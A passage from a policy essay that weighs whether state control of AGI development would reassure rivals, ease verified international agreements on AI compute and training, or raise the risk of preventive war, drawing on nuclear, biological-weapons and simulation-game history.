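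Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think advanced AI would make this problem worse. If the first country to build it gained a decisive strategic advantage, that advantage could be worth far more than anything the country had given up to appear harmless. The country's intentions could also change, because elections replace leaders and great power may tempt those who stay. Suppose inspections have lowered Chinese officials' estimate of the chance that the American government seeks dominance to 11%, but they see a 20% chance that a benign government will give way to a dominance-seeking one before AGI arrives. The chance they assign to facing a dominance-seeking government when AGI arrives then goes back up to 29%.

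Patell and Guest still think reassurance is possible, because a rival may also doubt that a decisive advantage is achievable or that the United States will get one. If Chinese officials put the odds of each at 50%, a 50% suspicion of American motives implies a 12.5% chance of being dominated, and an 11% suspicion implies less than 3%. A drop of this size might well be enough to prevent war, which is Patell and Guest's main concern. It might not be enough to stop racing, since a country can reasonably spend a great deal on its own AI to insure against a 3% chance of ruin.

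### What a state programme could offer

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI. A government can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs by paying for something at once, such as facilities for testing models. It can take on instalment costs, which continue into the future, such as recording how its data centres use their chips. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it recovers later if it behaves well.

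Patell and Guest argue that signals based on sunk or instalment costs would do little to reassure a rival who feared a decisive advantage, because the government pays those costs whatever it does later. A government seeking dominance would gladly pay them to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

Public promises have a different weakness, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment with a more encouraging result, but doubt that public punishment would be severe enough on its own.

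They see more promise in reducible costs. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Only a government that broke its word would lose its chips, as a good signal requires. But a country with superintelligence might be able to take the chips back by force, or might no longer need them.

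The actions that a cosmopolitan programme could take vary widely in cost:

| Signal | Why a dominance-seeker might avoid it | Cost in secrecy | Cost in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign staff | They could expose military work | High, as they could take methods home | Perhaps none, as good recruits speed up the work |
| Civilian control | The armed forces lose direct command | Low | Low, unless military funding goes too |
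| Published limits on use | It must break them openly or hide the breach | Low | Moderate if the limits rule out useful research |
| Shared benefits | Other countries grow stronger | Moderate, as users can learn from a model's answers | Moderate, as access helps others catch up |
| Foreign inspection | Inspectors may find weapons work | High | High if methods leak or training has to wait |

Including foreign staff would do little to reassure rivals, although it is the most appealing part of the questioner's proposal. The Manhattan Project relied on scientists born in Italy, Hungary, Germany and Denmark, and its purpose was still to build a bomb. Foreign staff can also badly compromise secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

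Civilian control is also easy to imitate. The civilian commission that took over American atomic research after the war went on making bombs.

Published limits would reassure rivals more if they affected how the models themselves behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave. But anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo the training based on those documents, so a rival would need to know that nobody had. Patell and Guest also warn that some signals could backfire. New rules for weapons designed with AI might reassure China about how the United States would use them, but would also suggest that such weapons were on the way.

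A rival would learn the most from inspecting the programme, but benign governments have good reasons to refuse inspection. Yoder regards this as a general difficulty with reassurance, since the most convincing gestures often make the country offering them vulnerable. If the United States risked losing half its lead through inspection, perhaps only 30% of benign governments would accept it. There would then be a 56% chance that a government that refused was seeking dominance, so China would learn almost nothing from a refusal and would struggle to tell most benign programmes from hostile ones.

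### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic technology under international control. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had published a plan for this in March. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, writes that the plan's main author, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did not want control to depend on secrecy. Knowledge of physics would spread, but nobody could make a bomb without uranium. The plan therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, oversee nuclear research and production, inspect for secret weapons work, and license peaceful uses. The authority would also do advanced research itself, because inspectors who only enforced rules might not recognise a new danger.

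Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He opened by telling the delegates that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). The language was cosmopolitan, but Baruch had made the terms stricter. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to stop them. The United States would begin to destroy its bombs only after the system was in place.

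The Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. It would have had to admit Western inspectors, and it believed that the United States already had an unfair advantage in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union relied on its veto for protection. Its own proposal, presented by Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order, putting disarmament before controls. The Americans refused because the Soviet Union could then have built bombs in secret, which it was already trying to do.

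The Baruch Plan was a weak signal of good faith, because an American government that wanted to keep its monopoly could have made the same offer. It would have given up nothing until everyone else had submitted to control. American conduct that summer made the offer less credible. On 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll. A month later the McMahon Act ended the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain.

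Soviet suspicion was also partly correct. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, by mid-1946 the US administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control. Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

A more generous offer might still have failed. Summerscales says the Soviets were cautiously interested in the original Acheson-Lilienthal plan, but they had made their own bomb a national priority the previous August. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for failure, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. They also warn against concluding too much from a single case, particularly since private companies lead AI development and AI is harder to check from outside than nuclear weapons. The clearest lesson is that eloquence did not stop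 each government from wanting the other to make the first dangerous concession.

### Atoms for Peace and CERN

In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower instead offered to share American nuclear knowledge for peaceful use with countries that promised not to build weapons. His proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957 with powers to inspect the world's nuclear materials but not to own them.

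The Soviet Union dismissed the programme as propaganda, although it joined the agency. It had reason to be unimpressed, because the offer put no limit on American weapons, which grew from more than 1,000 nuclear warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Sharing nuclear technology also helped some countries towards the bomb. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan as having received peaceful assistance and later built weapons.

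The AI equivalent would be a state programme that gave the world free medical models while secretly developing military ones. Poorer countries might be grateful, but the Chinese government would focus on the military work. A model is also easier to repurpose than a reactor, so the state would have to choose between sharing weak models, which would reassure few people, and strong ones, which would help rivals catch up.

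CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was multinational from the start. Twelve states signed its founding convention in 1953, including France and West Germany, which had been at war eight years earlier, and communist Yugoslavia. The convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Members can check for themselves that it complies, because they all send scientists and sit on the governing council.

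But CERN had an easier task than an AGI project would have. Particle physics offered no quick military advantage, and governments that wanted one pursued it elsewhere. Britain already had the bomb, and France built its own while helping to run CERN. CERN also did not include the main rival of the day, the Soviet Union, which founded a separate institute with its allies at Dubna in 1956, although the two laboratories later exchanged scientists. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* adds that AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses, which makes a scientific laboratory an imperfect model.

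### MacAskill's international project

The philosopher William MacAskill prefers the model of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes that the United States found an AGI project with eight allies. Four are US intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four are essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

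The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, the model weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, so nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed.

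These powers distinguish MacAskill's project from a national programme that claims to serve all humanity. A national programme can dismiss the foreign researchers it hires, and the president can abandon its promises at any time. In MacAskill's project, foreign governments would hold votes, switches and parts of the weights, and an American president who wanted to seize control would have to overcome them. A government bent on dominance would be reluctant to grant these powers, so granting them would be credible evidence that it did not seek dominance. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. As an alternative, he suggests that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own share.

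China would be less reassured than Japan or Germany, because America's allies would hold most of these powers. The founders would have 67% of the votes, leaving everyone else with at most 33%, just short of the third needed to block a major decision. Even if China joined and every other non-founder voted with it, it could not stop the founders from deploying a model they all wanted to deploy.

China would have some reasons to cooperate from outside. Under the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, countries that stop training the largest models and do not attack members would receive part of the project's profits, access to its models, and a commitment that nobody would use its AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than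 would otherwise happen, so that it could get far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. The Chinese government could see this as a rich alliance trying to build superintelligence first and threatening anyone who competed.

Intelsat's history is mixed evidence on whether such a programme would calm rivals. The United States dominated it at first, and the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. China joined Intelsat in 1977. By Forethought's account, Intelsat lasted as an intergovernmental body until 2001, when competition and the end of the Cold War led to its privatisation. But a country that stayed out of an AGI project might fear for its independence, which is a more serious concern than the worse telephone connections that countries risked by staying out of Intelsat.

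MacAskill says one disadvantage of his design is a greater risk of racing or conflict than under a project led by the United Nations, because China would be less likely to take part. But he thinks a UN-led project is less feasible. He has also become more hesitant about any international AGI project, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

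### Who talks about a race

An American government that claimed to serve all humanity would have to explain its earlier statements, which Carey contrasted with the companies' talk of public benefit. For example, the opening line of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that summer said the line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

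Such statements change a rival's starting beliefs. If they had already convinced Chinese officials that there was an 80% chance the United States sought dominance, the speech in the earlier example would lower that estimate only to 78%. Even accepting inspection would leave it at 33%.

But companies have also done much to spread the same message. In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors examined how technology companies and investors had used the story of a race with China. A Transformer article by one of the co-authors sets out much of their evidence. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) had already warned, in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely.

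In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the government on the AI Action Plan and used the rivalry to support every proposal in it.

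This evidence shows that companies promoted the race story and stood to gain from it, but it is weaker evidence that they created the government's hostility. American officials had their own reasons for concern after China published its 2017 plan, and Transformer accepts that some of the story's promoters believe it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that both company witnesses and a senator linked AI to American values. In the Brookings discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Edelman said that people overuse the idea of a race because it is simple, and that it does not drive most US policy.

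Carey's objection therefore gives only limited support to private ownership. Companies' claims to benefit the public are also weak evidence of their intentions, since a company interested only in profit would say the same. Chinese observers may not distinguish sharply between companies and the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that, after AlphaGo, Chinese military researchers consistently connected Google DeepMind's abilities with the power of the American state.

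A takeover could make the American message more consistent. CSET notes that commitments on AI are more credible when public and private leaders say compatible things, and a government that owned the laboratories could stop their managers from lobbying against its assurances. But it could not stop members of Congress or presidential candidates from promising to beat China, and Beijing would listen to them too.

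## Whether state control makes agreements easier to reach and check

The United States and China could also limit racing by agreeing to slow down together. Each government would have to make its own developers comply and let the other government verify that they had. State ownership would make compliance easier to enforce but could make it harder for the other government to verify.

### What an owner can promise

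A government that owned the country's only advanced AI programme could halt it with one order, without having to persuade investors, defeat companies in court or wait for Congress to pass a law. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that countries may refuse to restrain their companies unless they can see rivals doing the same. Two governments that each ran a single programme could agree to pause on the same day.

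Nationalisation would also leave inspectors fewer developers to watch. Suppose ten companies, five in each country, accept a limit on training, and each has a 5% chance per year of secretly breaking it. If inspectors catch 80% of violations, they would miss about one every ten years. With two state programmes, equally likely to cheat and equally easy to inspect, they would miss one every 50 years. But if secrecy cut the share they caught to 30%, they would miss one about every 14 years. If the programmes were also twice as likely to cheat, inspectors would miss one about every seven years, which is more often than with the ten companies.

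This calculation treats each company as acting alone. But a government that wants to cheat can ask a private company to do it, so the calculation applies mainly to violations that the companies' own governments would also want to stop. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the most serious cheats will be well-resourced states.

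A government that can stop its own AI programme with one order can restart it just as easily. A law that limits private companies takes longer to pass, but a later president cannot repeal it alone, and foreign governments can read it and follow the court cases. Congress could put similar limits on a state programme, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a classified programme was obeying them.

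### What private companies reveal

A private company reveals much about its work without any treaty. It publishes some research and sells access to its models, which foreign governments can test. Its engineers leave for competitors and take their knowledge with them. Publicly traded companies have to describe their business and its risks, and lawsuits can expose internal documents, as Elon Musk's case against OpenAI did with years of emails. A state programme could stop most of this by keeping its models off the market and its staff under security clearance.

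Such disclosures are more useful for estimating how advanced a company is than for proving that it has kept to a limit. A customer can see that a model is good at mathematics, but not how much computing power went into training the next one. Companies also keep secrets, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists the Coca-Cola formula alongside state secrets as information too sensitive for a scheme that would work well for road traffic data. But a government can order its own companies to admit inspectors, and no one has the authority to make it open a programme it runs itself.

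A government can bind private companies to an agreement without owning them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests placing full-time auditors inside AI developers, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Private utilities own many of those plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by requiring governments to admit international inspectors to private chemical factories.

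A legal right to inspect is not enough if states do not use it. Under the same convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever made such a demand.

### How information affects a race without an agreement

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues to include luck. It shows that rivals are safer when they can see each other's progress in some kinds of race but not others.

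Two states compete, and as before each one's performance, k, is its capability minus its level of safety. In the earlier model the state with the better performance always won. Here the first state's chance of winning is

1 / [1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))],

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose performance is 0.2 better than its rival's wins 55% of the time if m = 1, 77% if m = 6 and 88% if m = 10. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which line of research will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort had very uncertain results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb.

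Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know both sides' capabilities (public information), only their own (private information), or neither. As in the earlier model, the race can be safer when states know neither. But governments usually know roughly how good their own scientists are, so the comparison between public and private information is more realistic.

Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, because the leader can take precautions and stay ahead, while the laggard has little hope of catching up. But states that find they are close cut precautions drastically, because a small gain in performance could decide the race. When luck matters a great deal, cutting precautions gains little even in a close race, so public information is safer. Private information can be safer if decisiveness (m) is high, meaning that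 the outcome depends more on performance than on luck. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, private information becomes the safer option at m = 6.

The range of capabilities matters too. If the better performer always wins and enmity is 0.9, the model gives these risks of disaster:

| Range of capabilities | Each state knows both capabilities | Each state knows only its own |
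|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 63% | 65% |
| 0 to 3 | 27% | 13% |

Most of the danger comes from close races when information is public, and from weak winners, who take few precautions, when it is private. A weak state can win only if its rival is also weak. Widening the range of possible strengths makes it much less likely that both states are weak, but only somewhat less likely that the race is close.

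If nationalisation hid a country's progress, it would therefore tend to make the race more dangerous while research was still uncertain, and might make it safer near the end. Governments seem most likely to take over when AGI looks close, which is when secrecy does least harm in the model. However, the model leaves out agreements, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information would play a different role if states could make a slowdown conditional on each other's behaviour. Even where secrecy makes rival programmes more careful without an agreement, it could also prevent their governments from agreeing to stop.

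An agreement would be especially valuable if the losing programme could cause a disaster too. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses less safety when both run dangerous tests, because its own caution removes only part of the danger. AI developers are in this position, since a company or state in second place also trains and uses powerful models.

The paper illustrates its results with four historical cases:

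| | Small gap between rivals | Large gap between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's secret nuclear bombs: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| **Public information** | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | States without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 the Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. A rival's secrecy can therefore start an unnecessary build-up, but it can't fully explain this one, because the Americans kept building after they learned the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The example is also weaker evidence for the model, which is about cutting precautions rather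 than building more weapons.

### Checking chips

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for verifying limits on AI and divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring the data centres that countries declare, and finding any computing capacity that they hide. They consider finding hidden capacity the hardest task, and think existing proposals neglect it and chip tracking the most.

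Inspectors could track new chips because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or stop production if necessary.

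Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. But it has matched only 15% of the total to specific data centres, partly because it looked only for large ones.

Nationalisation could improve or spoil these records. A government that wanted to cooperate could hand over a complete inventory of its programme's chips, but one that wanted to cheat could move some to a secret site and remove them from the accounts. Epoch AI relies on building permits and company documents as well as satellite images, and a secret state programme might not produce either kind of document. Tracking new chips does not reveal old ones, so a takeover shortly before an agreement would be particularly suspicious.

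### Checking data centres and training runs

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that smaller sites are hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings. Scher and Thiergart add that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one large training run. Some researchers have also worried about undersea data centres, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes their feasibility for training the largest models as unclear.

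Inspectors could count chips and install cameras at sites a country has declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart think more access can often make up for immature technology. A government could grant that access to its own laboratories quickly, without negotiating with a company's lawyers. But it could also put the programme on a military base, where inspectors might see things unrelated to AI.

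Inspectors could check what the chips are doing through compute accounting. A data centre would record its work and then show that too little computing time is left over for a forbidden training run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If a forbidden run would take 1 million chip-hours and inspectors can confirm how the site used 6.8 million, the remaining 400,000 are too few. Inspectors would confirm the records partly by repeating samples of the work in a data centre that both countries trusted.

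Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check such claims. Three are technical:

- Security features inside the chips could keep a record of their work.
- Taps on the network could intercept data passing between chips.
- Sensors could compare power use and other physical measurements with the declared work.

The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any of the six could verify compliance, but that a determined state could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. A later proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would place a monitoring device on the link between a data centre and the outside world, so inspectors would not have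 to attach one to every chip.

### Checking research and the people who do it

Even perfect control of large data centres would not stop researchers from finding better methods. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3, from Meta, and V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came from work that used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. Researchers need more chips to test whether an idea works at scale, but a treaty that limited research would still rely heavily on people to report violations.

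Scher lists 28 ways to check such a treaty and names a secret state project as one of the three main threats. Scher gives whistleblowers the highest priority as a check on secret projects, and suggests anonymous channels, payments, and asylum for them and their families. The payments could be modelled on the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

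These measures would probably work less well in a state programme. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A government can choose its staff for loyalty and treat a report to foreign inspectors as espionage, although a treaty could require it to protect whistleblowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly acknowledges that its proposed domestic sting operations against illegal chip buyers could catch private groups, but probably not a violation run by the state itself.

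State ownership could help and hinder each kind of check:

| What inspectors check | How ownership could help | How it could hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | One complete inventory | Secret purchases, with no company accounts |
| Data centres | Fewer sites, and access by government order | Sites on military land |
| Training runs | One set of monitoring equipment and records | Code and model weights become state secrets |
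| Research staff | One list of people to interview | Vetted staff who risk prison for talking |

Most of the benefits of state ownership apply to sites and people that a government has declared, while most of the drawbacks apply to those it wants to hide. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right that hidden capacity is the hardest problem, ownership would mainly help inspectors with the easier part of their work.

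A state programme could reduce the drawbacks by planning for inspection from the start. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that an American AGI project include a team that develops ways to verify international agreements, preferably with foreign partners. The programme could also keep its largest training runs separate from weapons work. A government that did both could more easily accept a treaty later, because inspectors could check its AI training without seeing its other military secrets.

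### The Biological Weapons Convention and Biopreparat

The history of biological weapons shows both the advantage and the danger of state control. On 25 November 1969 the United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Because the government owned the programme, President Nixon could simply decide to end it, without buying out companies or compensating shareholders.

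Britain had proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons worldwide. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the United States and the Soviet Union removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the British draft. The Soviet Union signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, the year it took effect.

The Soviet government then broke it on an enormous scale. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress, Milton Leitenberg describes a programme with 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. They belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and to a new, nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Since biological research has many peaceful uses, a civilian institute could claim a peaceful purpose for most of its equipment.

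In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention provided no inspectors to check their claim. The West learned much more after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. When Britain and the United States protested in May 1990, Kanatjan Alibekov of Biopreparat took a draft denial to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov. By Alibekov's account, Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

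Whistleblowers exposed the programme, but only after it had violated the treaty for more than a decade. Even they knew only part of it, because Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions. Interviews with the staff of a state AI programme could be incomplete for the same reason. An engineer might know what one model could do without knowing that the armed forces were training another.

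Secrecy also made it harder for the United States to prove that it had stopped. In the late 1960s it ran a disinformation campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, says the campaign may have reinforced the Soviet belief that the Americans had never ended their work. In the 2014 testimony, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the campaign did not influence the decision to break the treaty. Both could be true, since Soviet leaders may have believed the Americans were cheating and wanted the weapons anyway.

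The case is good evidence that a state can hide a large violation in its own laboratories when a treaty has no inspectors, but weaker evidence that private ownership would have prevented this. The Soviet Union had no private biotechnology companies to compare with Biopreparat, and the government could have jailed anyone who talked, whoever employed them. An American state programme would face a more independent press and Congress, although classification would limit what they could see. Large AI projects are also easier to detect than biological weapons because they need a lot of electricity and many specialised chips.

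### The Intelligence Rising exercises

Nobody has tried to negotiate an AI agreement between two nationalised programmes, but a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising simulates something similar. Teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, usually one from each country. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports lessons from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

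Each turn represents about two years. Teams choose up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and decide how to spend their research effort. They can keep either choice secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often using dice. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who were working in or training for AI development or governance.

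In most games, the two states raced through companies by funding them, buying their services or partnering with them. States competed directly in what the paper calls a "large minority" of games, which often required nationalisation because the companies had better researchers and equipment. Here the paper counts public-private partnerships as nationalisation, so many of these cases were closer to deep integration than to a government takeover.

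In the exercises, cooperation was difficult and usually came only when governments imposed it, through nationalisation or a partnership. Gruetzemacher and colleagues judge that nationalisation combined with international agreements solved the coordination problem best and gave players the greatest chance of success. They found that China coordinated its side more easily, since the Chinese company often acted almost as part of the state. American companies more often acted without their government's knowledge, and in partnerships they often kept the final decision about releasing the most advanced AI. Players also tended to portray the companies as less responsible than either government. These findings are the exercises' main evidence for state control.

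But government control did not ensure that parties kept their agreements. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and in those games at least one party with substantial research resources usually cheated. The facilitator secretly asked each party whether it wanted to comply or cheat, and made cheating harder the more work the players had put into verification. Some agreements collapsed into cyber or military conflict. American elections could also undo cooperation, especially when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican and the new president abandoned the earlier strategy.

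In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI. Private ownership did not prevent this. When both governments stayed largely passive, American companies tended to pull ahead, often without addressing safety, and China sometimes responded with violence. The facilitators became much more worried about war over AI as they ran more games. They came to think that a good outcome often required an agreement guaranteeing each country's independence, because it gave the losing side less reason to attack.

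These findings rest mainly on the recollections of three facilitators. A fourth co-author, who had not run any games, asked each of them to write down lessons separately, then led a session in which they grouped their answers. The facilitators wrote reports soon after play for only 17 of the 43 games. They also helped design the exercise, so their expectations could have influenced the rules, the results and what they remembered. The paper gives no exact counts of how often nationalised and private programmes reached agreements or went to war.

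The rules also affected the results. An American team that tried to nationalise a company often had to pass extra checks, representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. This may be realistic, but it partly explains why China had greater success with nationalisation in the game. Players knew that the exercise would end after a few hours, and the winning conditions rewarded power. No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered the choice in almost every game. Real leaders, who would have to live with the result, might be more careful.

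The games also did not compare similar groups playing the same scenario with and without nationalisation. Governments often tried to take over companies near the end, when the race was already intense, so if those games ended badly, the race might have caused the nationalisation rather than the reverse. Late takeovers also left little time for diplomacy, and negotiations under time pressure usually failed to produce terms that satisfied both states. Players had the best chance of success when they recognised the problem early and built trust over several simulated years before signing an agreement with strong verification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore advise governments to study nationalisation well before they might need it.

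## Sabotage and war when AI is treated as a superweapon

In the Intelligence Rising games, the side that was behind sometimes attacked instead of negotiating. A real government might also attack now if it expected advanced AI to make its rival much stronger later. Political scientists call this a preventive attack. If a state nationalised its AI research, that could affect how much a rival fears the state's future strength, how easily the rival could stop the programme, and what the rival would risk by trying.

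### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful settlement should always leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that a rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is strong. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way even between states that know everything relevant about each other.

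A simple test shows when attack pays. Let everything the two states are competing over be worth 1. The declining state has a chance p of winning a war today, which would cost it c. If it waits, it expects to end up with a share s. It gains by attacking if

p − c > s.

Suppose p is 0.5 and the later share is 0.1. If war costs 0.2, attacking is worth 0.3 and waiting only 0.1, so the state does better to attack. If war costs 0.45, attacking is worth only 0.05, so the state does better to wait. The two options are equally good if war costs 0.4.

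If the damage from war is 0.2 for each side, both states expect 0.3 from fighting, so both would prefer a permanent even split. But after the shift the rising state could take 0.9, and its rival cannot hold it to 0.5.

The rising state could offer compensation in advance, but a rapid shift leaves little time to provide it. Suppose the period before the shift accounts for a fifth of everything at stake. Even if the rising state gave up everything during that period, its rival would get 0.2 then and a tenth of the remaining 0.8 later. The total of 0.28 is less than the 0.3 the rival expects from attacking. If the shift came more slowly and the earlier period accounted for a quarter of everything at stake, the same offer would be worth 0.325, and a deal could prevent the war.

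Nuclear weapons make attack less attractive by raising its cost, c. A 10% chance of a nuclear war that cost five times what was at stake would add 0.5 to c, enough to rule out attack in this example. A belief that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage makes attack more attractive, because it lowers the share a state expects to keep.

How firmly leaders hold that belief also matters. Suppose a government thinks its share might either fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.5. If the loss from war is 0.2, attacking is worthwhile only if the government thinks the fall is more than 50% likely. That threshold drops to 25% if the loss from war is 0.1 and rises to 75% if it is 0.3.

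### Why the case for a race may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* applies this logic to an American state project to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions behind the case for such a project: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They ask what would follow if both were true, without defending either.

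To dominate a nuclear power, the winner of an AI race would have to overcome that power's ability to retaliate. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded. They might hope to keep the fighting limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, since Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear war.

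Katzke and Futerman find only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might fail to see how important superintelligence was, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The United States might keep the project secret, but the project's size makes that unlikely. Or rivals might think they could win the race themselves, in which case the United States could not count on winning.

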